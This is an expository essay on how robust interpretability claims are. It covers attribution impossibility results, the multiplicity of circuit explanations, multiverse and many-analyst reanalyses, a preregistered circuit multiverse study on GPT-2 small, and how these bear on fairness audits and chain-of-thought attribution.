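Many users want to know what would happen if an input changed slightly, for example whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing at predicting this.

A one-variable example shows why. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model P is $f(x) = x$. Model Q rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the variable scores 1 in both models. Yet a slight increase in the input raises P's output and lowers Q's. The score measures the total change in output from the baseline to the input, but the user wanted to know how the output responds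 to a small change at the input.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions that behave in any chosen way near the input. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

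Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1. For a small enough neighbourhood, however, the plain gradient can show without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

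This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

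The theorem still allows integrated gradients to be used to divide up the difference in output between an input and a baseline. But without further knowledge of the model, that division can't be used to answer questions about small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and rerunning the model instead. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output can't change too steeply.

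*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about correlated features. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't also be stable across models unless it sometimes leaves the two features unordered. This instability comes from having several models, so it would remain even if every analyst used the same settings. The paper includes a computer-checked proof in Lean.

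### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit a single model, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One of their two searches started from circuits. They deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining piece that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for all the ways to read each piece's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. This produced 85 circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

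Starting from algorithms, they wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could correspond to each gate. A match required that changing the neurons affect the network's output exactly as changing the gate affected the algorithm's. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this causal test, which is much stricter than checking the output alone, didn't single out one explanation.

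As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers.

These counts overstate how many distinct explanations a researcher would care about, because they treat two circuits that differ by a single connection as separate. The circuit search also ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, so the full-model tests described in the previous section could eliminate some candidates. Neither point shows that there is a unique explanation, since the algorithm search intervened in the full network and still found more than one. Preferring the smallest circuit also left more than one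 candidate.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Several explanations can be useful if they only have to predict what the model will do or show how to control it. But it matters a great deal for a claim that the model uses one algorithm rather than another. They acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models, though they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

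### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also published conflicting explanations of real experiments. In these experiments, a network's task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items into the single permutation that has the same effect. Five items have 120 permutations, so researchers can check a network on every possible pair.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that small networks compose permutations by multiplying matrices. The network represents permutations $a$ and $b$ as matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ and multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. It then compares the result with each candidate answer $c$ by taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

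In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but concluded instead that most neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 5 in first place. A neuron fires only when the combined permutation is outside its set, and enough of these neurons together rule out every answer except the correct one.

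Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a one-dimensional case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They also tested their account by reversing the sign of the inputs' contributions to the neurons. As they had predicted, reversing one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%.

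Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For the main matrix representation of five items, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A neuron built from such a set shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues prove that any input weights with both patterns must have this form. Each earlier team had correctly described one property of the same neurons, but they inferred different algorithms, and neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine.

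The new account also explains why networks in the first paper learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs at least 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program based on cosets guaranteed only 0% for each of 100 networks. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, and took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and many of those did not fit the account. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half.

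They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction. A successful prediction about an intervention therefore only weakly supports an explanation if a rival explanation would have predicted the same result. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a later study of the same task, treats the two approaches as unified.

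### Running every specification

A multiverse analysis handles conflicts between settings by running every defensible setting. Gelman and three colleagues introduced the name in 2016, when they reanalysed a study claiming that fertility affected women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on whether they were single. In the first of the study's two experiments, the result for religiosity had a p-value of 0.012.

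Gelman and his colleagues listed five decisions, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether women who are dating count as single. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They removed 60 inconsistent combinations and ran the other 120, of which only 7 gave a significant result.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed displaying such results as a specification curve. The analyst plots the estimates from smallest to largest, above a grid that marks which options produced each one. A reader can then see whether one option accounts for all the results at one end. The estimates must be in the same unit, but in attribution a signed sum and an L2 norm don't share one. An analyst can instead plot something comparable, such as a word's rank, or record which claim each specification supports.

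Two numbers summarise those claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications yield claim $c$, then

$$\text{modal share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that yield the most common claim. The flip rate is the proportion of pairs of specifications that yield different claims.

Suppose an analysis combines 2 baselines, 3 reductions (signed sum, L1 norm and L2 norm) and 3 pooling rules, giving 18 specifications. Suppose 12 yield claim A, that one word matters most, and 6 yield claim B, that another word does. The modal share is 12/18 = 0.67. Of the 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs of specifications, 12 × 6 = 72 disagree, so the flip rate is 0.47. Two analysts who picked different specifications at random would therefore disagree almost half the time, even though two-thirds of the specifications yield the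 same claim. With only two claims, the flip rate for this grid can't exceed 0.53, which an even split would give.

Neither number locates the disagreement. Suppose all six B results come from the L2 norm:

| Decision changed on its own | Pairs compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 0 |
| Reduction | 18 | 12 |
| Pooling | 18 | 0 |

The conflict then comes entirely from the choice of reduction, and the analyst can ignore the other two decisions. If the B results were scattered across the grid, the modal share and flip rate would be the same, but no single decision would explain the conflict. The next section covers a much larger grid of circuit analyses in GPT-2 small.

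### Objections to multiverse analysis

Researchers have to decide which specifications are defensible, and they can disagree about that as much as about the original analysis. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) gives an example from research on teenagers and technology. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that digital technology had at most a small association with well-being. Another team doubted some of the choices, ran its own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

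Analysts can partly answer this objection by taking the options from published practice, as the 2016 reanalysis did by drawing on the original researchers' other papers. For attribution, faithfulness tests can also exclude a few settings, such as averaging raw gradients over BERT's embedding dimensions. If the analyst publishes every specification, readers who still object can recompute the results for the subset they accept. But an analyst who chooses the options after seeing the results can still shape the outcome.

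Another objection is that specifications with different estimands don't belong in one count. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse analysis in political science whose results appeared to vary widely. A critic chose one clear estimand, found that many of the models weren't justified for estimating it, and showed that those models had produced much of the variability.

The 18-specification grid has the same problem. Only the signed sum is suitable for a claim that a word pushed the output in a particular direction. Its six specifications all support A, so the flip rate is 0. If the claim is about the size of a word's influence regardless of direction, only the two norms are suitable, and their specifications split six to six, for a flip rate of 0.55. The overall flip rate of 0.47 applies to neither claim. The two baselines also correspond to different questions, so a strict analyst would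 separate those as well.

Rohrer and colleagues reply that mixing estimands is reasonable when the aim is to criticise a published claim. If a paper says only that a word was "important", the researchers could have chosen any of these quantities, and the spread of results shows how vague the claim is. But the mixture is a poor guide to what the model does.

A modal share of 0.67 means that 67% of the specifications favor A, not that A has a 67% chance of being true. Rohrer and colleagues point out that specifications may not be equally likely to be right, and that many of them depend on one another. For example, adding the mean to the grid as a fourth reduction contributes six more results for A but no new information, because the mean always ranks words in the same order as the sum. The modal share still rises to 0.75, and the flip rate falls to 0.39.

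Some researchers recommend a stricter reading, in which any result from a defensible specification remains possible, even if only one specification produces it. This avoids false probabilities, but one questionable specification can then leave a claim open. For attribution, it is usually more informative to report which decision changes the claim and whether that decision also changes the estimand.

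### 457 analysts and 100 studies

Another way to measure this variation is to ask many people to analyse the same data. Their choices show what researchers would actually do, whereas a grid gives every combination equal weight. Aczel and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) did this with 457 analysts and a stratified random sample of 100 social and behavioural studies from 2009 to 2018. For each study, at least five analysts independently tested the same claim.

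Only 34 of the 100 claims had every analyst's support, but a simple majority supported 80. The numerical estimates were less stable. Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Thirty-four percent of reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Every reanalysis came within 0.05 in only 5 of the 95 studies with a usable original estimate.

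The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. Results were no closer to the originals when analysts rated their own expertise highly or when samples were larger. Study design did seem to matter. Nearly half of the claims from experiments were confirmed by every analyst who tested them, compared with less than a third of those from observational data.

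Five analysts per study are too few to show the full range of defensible analyses. The analysts also had access to the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published approach. The project left out studies whose results the team could not reproduce using the original procedure. All three limitations could make the claims look more robust than they are. However, some analysts may have wanted to find a different answer, which would make the claims look less robust.

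In the Max Planck Society's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026), Aczel says the findings show that a single analysis often understates the uncertainty, but don't discredit earlier research. Barnabas Szaszi, who led the project with Aczel, recommends multiverse and many-analyst studies especially for questions of high scientific or social importance.

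## A multiverse analysis of circuit claims in GPT-2 small

A preregistered study from August 2026 applied multiverse analysis to circuits. It tested whether two competent analysts, using the same software on the same model, would reach the same conclusion about how the model works. On the study's main measure, they would disagree almost three-quarters of the time, but much of that disagreement comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones.

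### Seven choices and 15,840 specifications

The model is GPT-2 small and the task is indirect object identification, choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence. The study varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

- the wording of the prompts
- the corruption, which is the way of altering a prompt for comparison
- the ablation, which sets what replaces the activity on an edge
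- the discovery objective, which guides the search for important edges
- the metric for evaluating the resulting circuit
- the threshold that the circuit has to meet
- the random seed

Crossing the options for the seven choices gave 15,840 specifications. A rule fixed in advance used the threshold to set the size of each circuit, so size was not one of the choices. The circuits had ten different sizes, between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Specifications that failed the rule produced no claim, which left 7,561 specifications.

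### From a circuit to a statement in a technical file

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes how those systems reach their decisions. Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, doesn't call for circuits, but a provider could cite one as evidence. The study tests this kind of evidence on a task that researchers know well, choosing between two names, which is not a high-risk use.

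To compare circuits, the study turned each one into a statement of the kind Annex IV asks for. A short program did this by fixed rules, with no human judgement or language model involved, so identical circuits always gave identical statements. In the main version, written for a person who oversees the system, the statement has two parts. It names the part of the model where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers), and it describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. That makes nine possible claims. The 7,561 specifications divided among them as follows:

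| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

The most common claim, with a share of 41%, is a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28%, is a sparse circuit in the late layers. The flip rate is 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.738).

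The study describes the two leading claims as contradictory. They do disagree about where most of the circuit lies, but they conflict less as descriptions of how it works. In the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues published for this task, early heads detect that a name has been repeated and late heads copy the other name to the output. If one analysis picked up mainly the first step and another mainly the last, they would give opposite answers under a rule that allows only one location, even though both steps belong to the same process.

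Less detailed statements were more stable, but not by enough to remove the problem. The study also wrote statements for a person affected by a decision, and tried three levels of detail for each reader:

| Reader and level of detail | Possible claims | Flip rate | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person, coarse | 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Affected person, medium | 4 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Affected person, fine | 8 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
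| Overseer, coarse | 3 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Overseer, medium | 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Overseer, fine | 12 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

### Which choices matter

If all analysts used the same evaluation metric, the flip rate would fall to 0.59. Fixing any one of the other six choices leaves it between 0.70 and 0.73, and fixing the random seed has almost no effect. The study concludes that no single standard would solve the problem.

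The choices that affect the size of the circuit are different. The interaction between ablation and corruption accounts for 79% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounts for less than 1%. According to the study, a standards body that looked only at circuit structure would standardise the ablation, which would barely improve the stability of the claims.

That warning holds for fixing the ablation alone, but an interaction is a reason to test the two choices together. Suppose ablation A gives small circuits with corruption 1 and large ones with corruption 2, while ablation B does the reverse. Fixing only the ablation or only the corruption still allows both sizes, but fixing both allows only one. Rules that specify the pair could therefore reduce the variation in results much more than the one-at-a-time figures suggest.

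### Tiny circuits and huge ones

Holding circuit size fixed reduces the flip rate from 0.73 to 0.27, far more than fixing any of the seven choices. The table below gives the flip rate within each size, next to the rate for randomly chosen edges:

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
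| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sixty percent of the specifications produce circuits of either 10 or 10,000 edges, the smallest and largest sizes. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the same claim. That claim must be "early and distributed", because the only other claim that occurs that often describes a sparse circuit, and these circuits contain nearly a third of the model's edges. They account for two-thirds of the "early and distributed" claims, the most common claim in the study. Most of the "late and sparse" claims must come from 10-edge circuits, assuming the rule classifies every circuit of that size as sparse.

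The main contradiction, between early and late layers, is largely a contrast between circuits of 10,000 edges and circuits of 10. About 79% of pairs of specifications compare circuits of different sizes, and the published figures imply that 85% of those pairs disagree. Some of this disagreement follows from the wording of the claim, which includes a word for how spread out the circuit is. It's also doubtful that a circuit of 10,000 edges locates the behaviour anywhere in particular.

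The study dealt with this by limiting the claim to layers, without size, and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate was again 0.27 (0.255 to 0.286), still above the preregistered limit. This is the best single figure for disagreement about where the behaviour is located, but it averages over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. Circuits of 5,000 edges all give the same claim, as do circuits of 10,000 edges. Without those two sizes, the nine-claim flip rate for equal-sized circuits is about 0.45. Two analysts who both report a 10-edge circuit, the kind that looks most like an explanation, would disagree almost half the time.

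### The comparison with random circuits

To test whether discovered circuits give more stable claims than randomly chosen edges, the study built 1,000 random multiverses, replacing every circuit with a random set of the same number of edges. The discovered circuits seemed to give less stable claims, with a flip rate of 0.73 compared with 0.68 for the random sets.

The reason is that GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in total. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all of them, so it always produces the same claim. Circuits that large make up 45% of the specifications, and their automatic agreement lowers the random flip rate. Among pairs of equal size, the order reverses, and the flip rate is 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for the random ones. For layers alone, the rates are 0.27 and 0.38.

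The study concludes that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones once the comparison is fair. That's true on average and at every size up to 200 edges, but from 500 to 2,000 edges the discovered circuits are far less stable. This doesn't make random circuits better, since the claim about them is stable only because it would be the same whatever the model had learned.

### What the discards did

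The study discarded 52% of its specifications. One of the seven documented discovery objectives didn't run at all on the software library's own standard task. Some metrics lost many more specifications than others, so circuits judged by comprehensiveness (how much performance drops when the circuit is removed) were overrepresented in the final set.

Losing more specifications from one metric than another can change the flip rate without changing any circuit. Suppose metric A always leads to "early" and metric B always to "late", with 100 specifications each. The modal share and the flip rate are both 0.50. If 80 of metric B's specifications fail, the modal share rises to 0.83 and the flip rate falls to 0.28. In the real study, uneven losses could have raised or lowered the flip rate. The discard rule was at least preregistered, and no failed specifications were repaired after the failures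 were seen. The figure of 0.73 therefore describes the remaining specifications, not the original grid.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

The circuits behind the claims have little in common, with a median overlap of 4%. This is partly because their sizes differ. A 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.1% with a 10,000-edge one, and 18% of all pairs combine those two sizes. Méloux and colleagues found similar instability when they changed the settings.

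Two circuits of similar size can both work and still share few edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for a second circuit for the same task while penalising use of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each favoured the correct name on 100% of the prompts with every other edge set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

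This raises the most serious objection to the multiverse study. A model may have several routes that can each carry the same information, and a search that removes unnecessary edges has to remove some of them. Small differences in the settings could then determine which route remains. The resulting circuits would look different and lead to different statements, even though they reflect the same mechanism.

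*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, supplies the main evidence for this view. In its copying task, the model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 between circuits from the same band and 0.37 between circuits from different bands.

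Edges found for only one word-frequency band helped almost as much on the other bands. In the largest model, adding these edges to those shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 0.76 on the band they came from and by 0.73 on the others. This suggests that the circuits for rare and common words don't use different mechanisms, since edges found only for rare words would then help mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

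The researchers also took the internal vector at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as the 23rd of 24 in one model, where the vector may already contain the answer. They therefore show that the models store answers in the same form for rare and common words, but not that the models compute them in the same way.

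A control experiment makes the transfer results more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. They kept six models in which separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these models, by contrast, the same pipeline found circuits with an overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models built to have them. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, edges again transferred almost fully between bands.

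These results show that low overlap between circuits is poor evidence of different mechanisms, a point Méloux and colleagues had already made for toy networks. But the results do not show that the multiverse circuits share a mechanism, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words and kept the analytic settings fixed, whereas the multiverse study changed the settings.

### Does agreement on individual examples answer the objection?

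The multiverse study replies that circuits with the same mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts. It found that two circuits agreed on whether a prompt came out right 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable, so the study also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. If each circuit is right on 90% of prompts, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1% by chance, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Observed agreement of 0.82 would give a kappa of 0, and 0.91 would give 0.5. The study's kappa was 0.015, so the prompts one circuit got wrong were almost no help in predicting which prompts another would get wrong.

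This rules out the idea that the circuits are interchangeable prompt by prompt. It doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, for three reasons.

Some of the circuits barely work. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. If accuracy means preferring the correct name to the other one, as it does in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, then 0.51 is no better than chance. Two circuits with independent random outputs would have a kappa of about 0, and comparing them can't reveal anything about mechanisms in the full model.

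Accurate circuits can also share a mechanism but make unrelated errors. Suppose the full model prefers the correct name by 1 logit on every prompt. Two circuits each keep most of the model's mechanism, but the missing edges add random disturbances to the logit difference, and each circuit fails when its own disturbance outweighs the 1-logit lead. The circuits then fail on different prompts, and kappa is near zero. Conversely, two circuits that use different algorithms could fail on the same difficult prompts and have a high kappa. The two circuits with 100% accuracy agree on every prompt, but their kappa is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

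The copying experiments provide direct evidence against this reply. Kappa between two of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits was near zero when both came from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 when they came from different bands. Yet same-band circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy when tested on each other's data. If a kappa near zero proved that mechanisms differ, the same method would have to find a new mechanism each time it ran on the same kind of input.

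Oddly, circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands. Same-band circuits came from separate draws of the data, each with its own test sequences. If the comparison paired different sequences, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were, and the check would provide little evidence. Even then, the cross-band values would be low for circuits that otherwise seem interchangeable.

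The study's related claim, that statements differ more than the circuits' behaviour does, also depends on size. Pooled across sizes, circuits disagreed on 40% of prompts and statements differed in 73% of pairs, a gap of 0.33, well above the preregistered minimum of 0.10. Within a single size, the gap was below the minimum at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those. The study reports both results and warns that the pooled result alone would be misleading.

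The objection therefore remains open. Resolving it would require transfer tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, run on multiverse circuits that perform the task well but support different claims. Even if those circuits shared a mechanism, a regulator who read "mainly in the early layers" in one file and "mainly in the late layers" in another still wouldn't know what to conclude.

### A rule for filing claims

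The study proposes a test that a provider would have to pass before putting an interpretability claim in a technical file. The provider lists every defensible option, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. It then runs the specifications and calculates the modal share. It may file the claim only if

$$\text{modal share} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement. The provider would also report the flip rate, the discards for each option and the results within groups such as circuit size. The loosest tolerance in the preregistration was 0.20, which requires a modal share of 0.80. All six versions of the claim failed. The closest was the two-way statement for an affected person, at 0.73.

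This rule spares a regulator from deciding which ablation or metric is correct. But it also leaves the provider in control of the list, and near-duplicates of a favourable option can lift a claim over the limit without any new evidence, just as adding the mean raised the modal share of the 18-specification grid. A regulator would need to check the list for near-duplicates, and so would still have to judge analytic choices.

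Claims can also pass the rule when they are stable but uninformative. Random sets of 1,000 edges always give the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. A claim vague enough to fit every circuit would pass too. The rule could therefore supplement a comparison with random circuits and a test of whether the circuit performs the task, as a minimum requirement, but it could not replace them.

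### One model, one task

The results show that defensible settings can lead to opposite claims on one of the most heavily studied tasks in circuit research, but they can't show how often this happens elsewhere. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and larger models have more components that a circuit could include. According to the study, the flip rate could rise or fall with scale, and this is the limitation most likely to change its result.

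A preregistered replication on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture, had not been run at publication. The plan uses the same seven choices, with three seeds instead of five, and defines what would count as a failure to replicate. A second task was designed but not run.

The study calls its flip rate a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible options, including a method called optimal ablation. This doesn't follow, because adding an option would lower the flip rate if its circuits mostly supported the leading claim.

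Narrower claims about the same task can be much firmer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture but different random seeds. They asked how few attention heads are enough to carry the answer, rather than where the behaviour mostly lies. They ran one prompt, replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from a second prompt, and counted a success if the model switched to the second prompt's answer. For each model, they tested all 16,384 combinations of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

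The claim is then precise enough to test, for example that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. He and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed depends on $D^*$, the information that each trial provides for telling the real model apart from the most similar one in which the claim is false. With a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, a procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

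$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. At an error rate of 5%, that is about 300 trials if $D^*$ is 0.01 and 3,000 if it is 0.001. Simply picking the best-looking set of heads on 100 prompts is much less reliable. When a claim was false but close to the threshold, that approach asserted it 38% of the time.

He and colleagues then preregistered claims and their expected cost for seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, about nine in ten of them within the predicted cost range. This guarantee covers errors from limited data for a given kind of intervention, list of candidate heads and success threshold. Another analyst could defend a threshold of 95% instead of 90% and correctly report a larger circuit, but both reports would state the threshold, so a reader could see that the analysts had tested different claims.

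## Which safety-relevant claims survive reanalysis

Most of the reversals so far involved film reviews, toy functions or a task about names. Safety researchers make claims of the same form about whether a model discriminates, hides its reasons or deceives its users. The analytic choices that can overturn such a claim depend largely on its content.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Main threats |
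|---|---|---|
| Influence | The word "she" affects the score | Unnatural replacements, noise |
| Ranking | "She" matters more than "engineer" | Baseline, target, reduction, pooling |
| Location | Late layers carry out the behaviour | Ablation, metric, circuit size |
| Non-use | The model ignores gender | Cancellation, redundancy, cut-offs, too few inputs |

A claim that an input influences a model's output needs only one sound demonstration. If swapping a word reliably changes the model's label, the word has some influence, even if a second method gives it a score of zero. The main danger is that the effect is an artefact. For example, deleting a word may leave text so odd that deleting any other word would have changed the label too.

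Ranking claims are less likely to survive reanalysis. Two methods can both show that two words matter but rank them in opposite orders, as sums and norms often do. A location claim requires both that the parts in one place have influence and that the parts elsewhere have much less. The second requirement is close to a claim that the model does not use those other parts, and it has the same weaknesses.

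A claim that a model does not use a component covers every relevant input and every combination of components, so one counterexample refutes it. Low attribution scores are weak evidence for such a claim because models often have backup components. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports an example in transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's multilayer perceptrons using a large dictionary of features. Removing most features one at a time had no effect, because others made up for the loss. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any measurable effect, and the method could only rank the rest at random. An analyst who assumed that features with no effect were unused would have dismissed most of the dictionary.

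### Why a mistaken "not used" costs the most

Suppose an auditor screens 100 possible shortcuts, and the model uses 5 of them. The screen misses 20% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so it flags about 14 in total, 4 of them real. The auditor can check each flag by changing the input and rerunning the model, so false alarms only take time to rule out. But nobody checks the fifth real shortcut, because the screen didn't flag it, and the model goes into use with it.

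If the auditor adds a second setting and follows up anything either setting flags, the expected number of missed shortcuts falls from 1 to 0.2, and the number of flags rises to about 23. These figures assume the two settings make independent errors, but settings of the same method usually share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

A majority rule is therefore a bad way to establish that a model does not use an identity word. If 15 of 18 specifications leave the word out of the top five, the modal share is 0.83, which would pass the 0.80 limit from the circuit study, even though an auditor most needs to follow up the three specifications that put the word in the top five.

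### Audits for identity words and other shortcuts

Suppose an auditor checks whether a classifier that scores job applications responds to gender by computing attribution scores and seeing whether words such as "she" rank highly. This check could miss a real effect because the ranking can depend on how the scores are aggregated. In the planted-shortcut experiments on BERT, replacing the L2 norm of the gradient with the mean pushed the planted word out of first place in most reviews.

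The choice of baseline can also hide the effect. Suppose that, compared with a mask token, "she" changes the score by −0.05 and "he" changes it by +0.45. An attribution for an application containing "she" gives the word almost no credit, yet replacing it with "he" raises the score by 0.5. The attribution is correct relative to the mask, but a discrimination audit needs to compare "she" with "he".

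Averaging can also hide the pronoun's effect. If "she" raises the score for nursing jobs and lowers it for engineering jobs, the two effects can cancel. Removing only the pronoun may change nothing if the name "Maria" also reveals the applicant's gender.

A better design starts with pairs of applications that differ only in gender. The auditor changes the name, pronouns and other markers together and reports the effects separately for each type of job, then changes one marker at a time to find out which ones matter. Swapping irrelevant words, such as "Tuesday" for "Thursday", shows how much the score changes when nothing relevant has changed.

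The number of pairs tested limits how strongly an analyst can claim that a model doesn't use gender. If the hiring decision doesn't change in any of 300 representative pairs, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For a company that handles 200,000 applications a year, that would be up to 2,000 decisions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no changes. These limits apply only to the kinds of application and gender marker tested, but the statement that "gender was not among the top words" doesn't provide any limit on the rate.

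### Which reasoning steps matter

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. People who monitor that text for signs of trouble want to know which steps affected the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for identifying those steps, and compares it with the earlier sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*.

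AttriCoT divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs. It removes one unit at a time and measures the change in the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. It then fits a linear model to the results. When every test removes just one unit, a unit's fitted score is the drop in log-probability that its removal causes.

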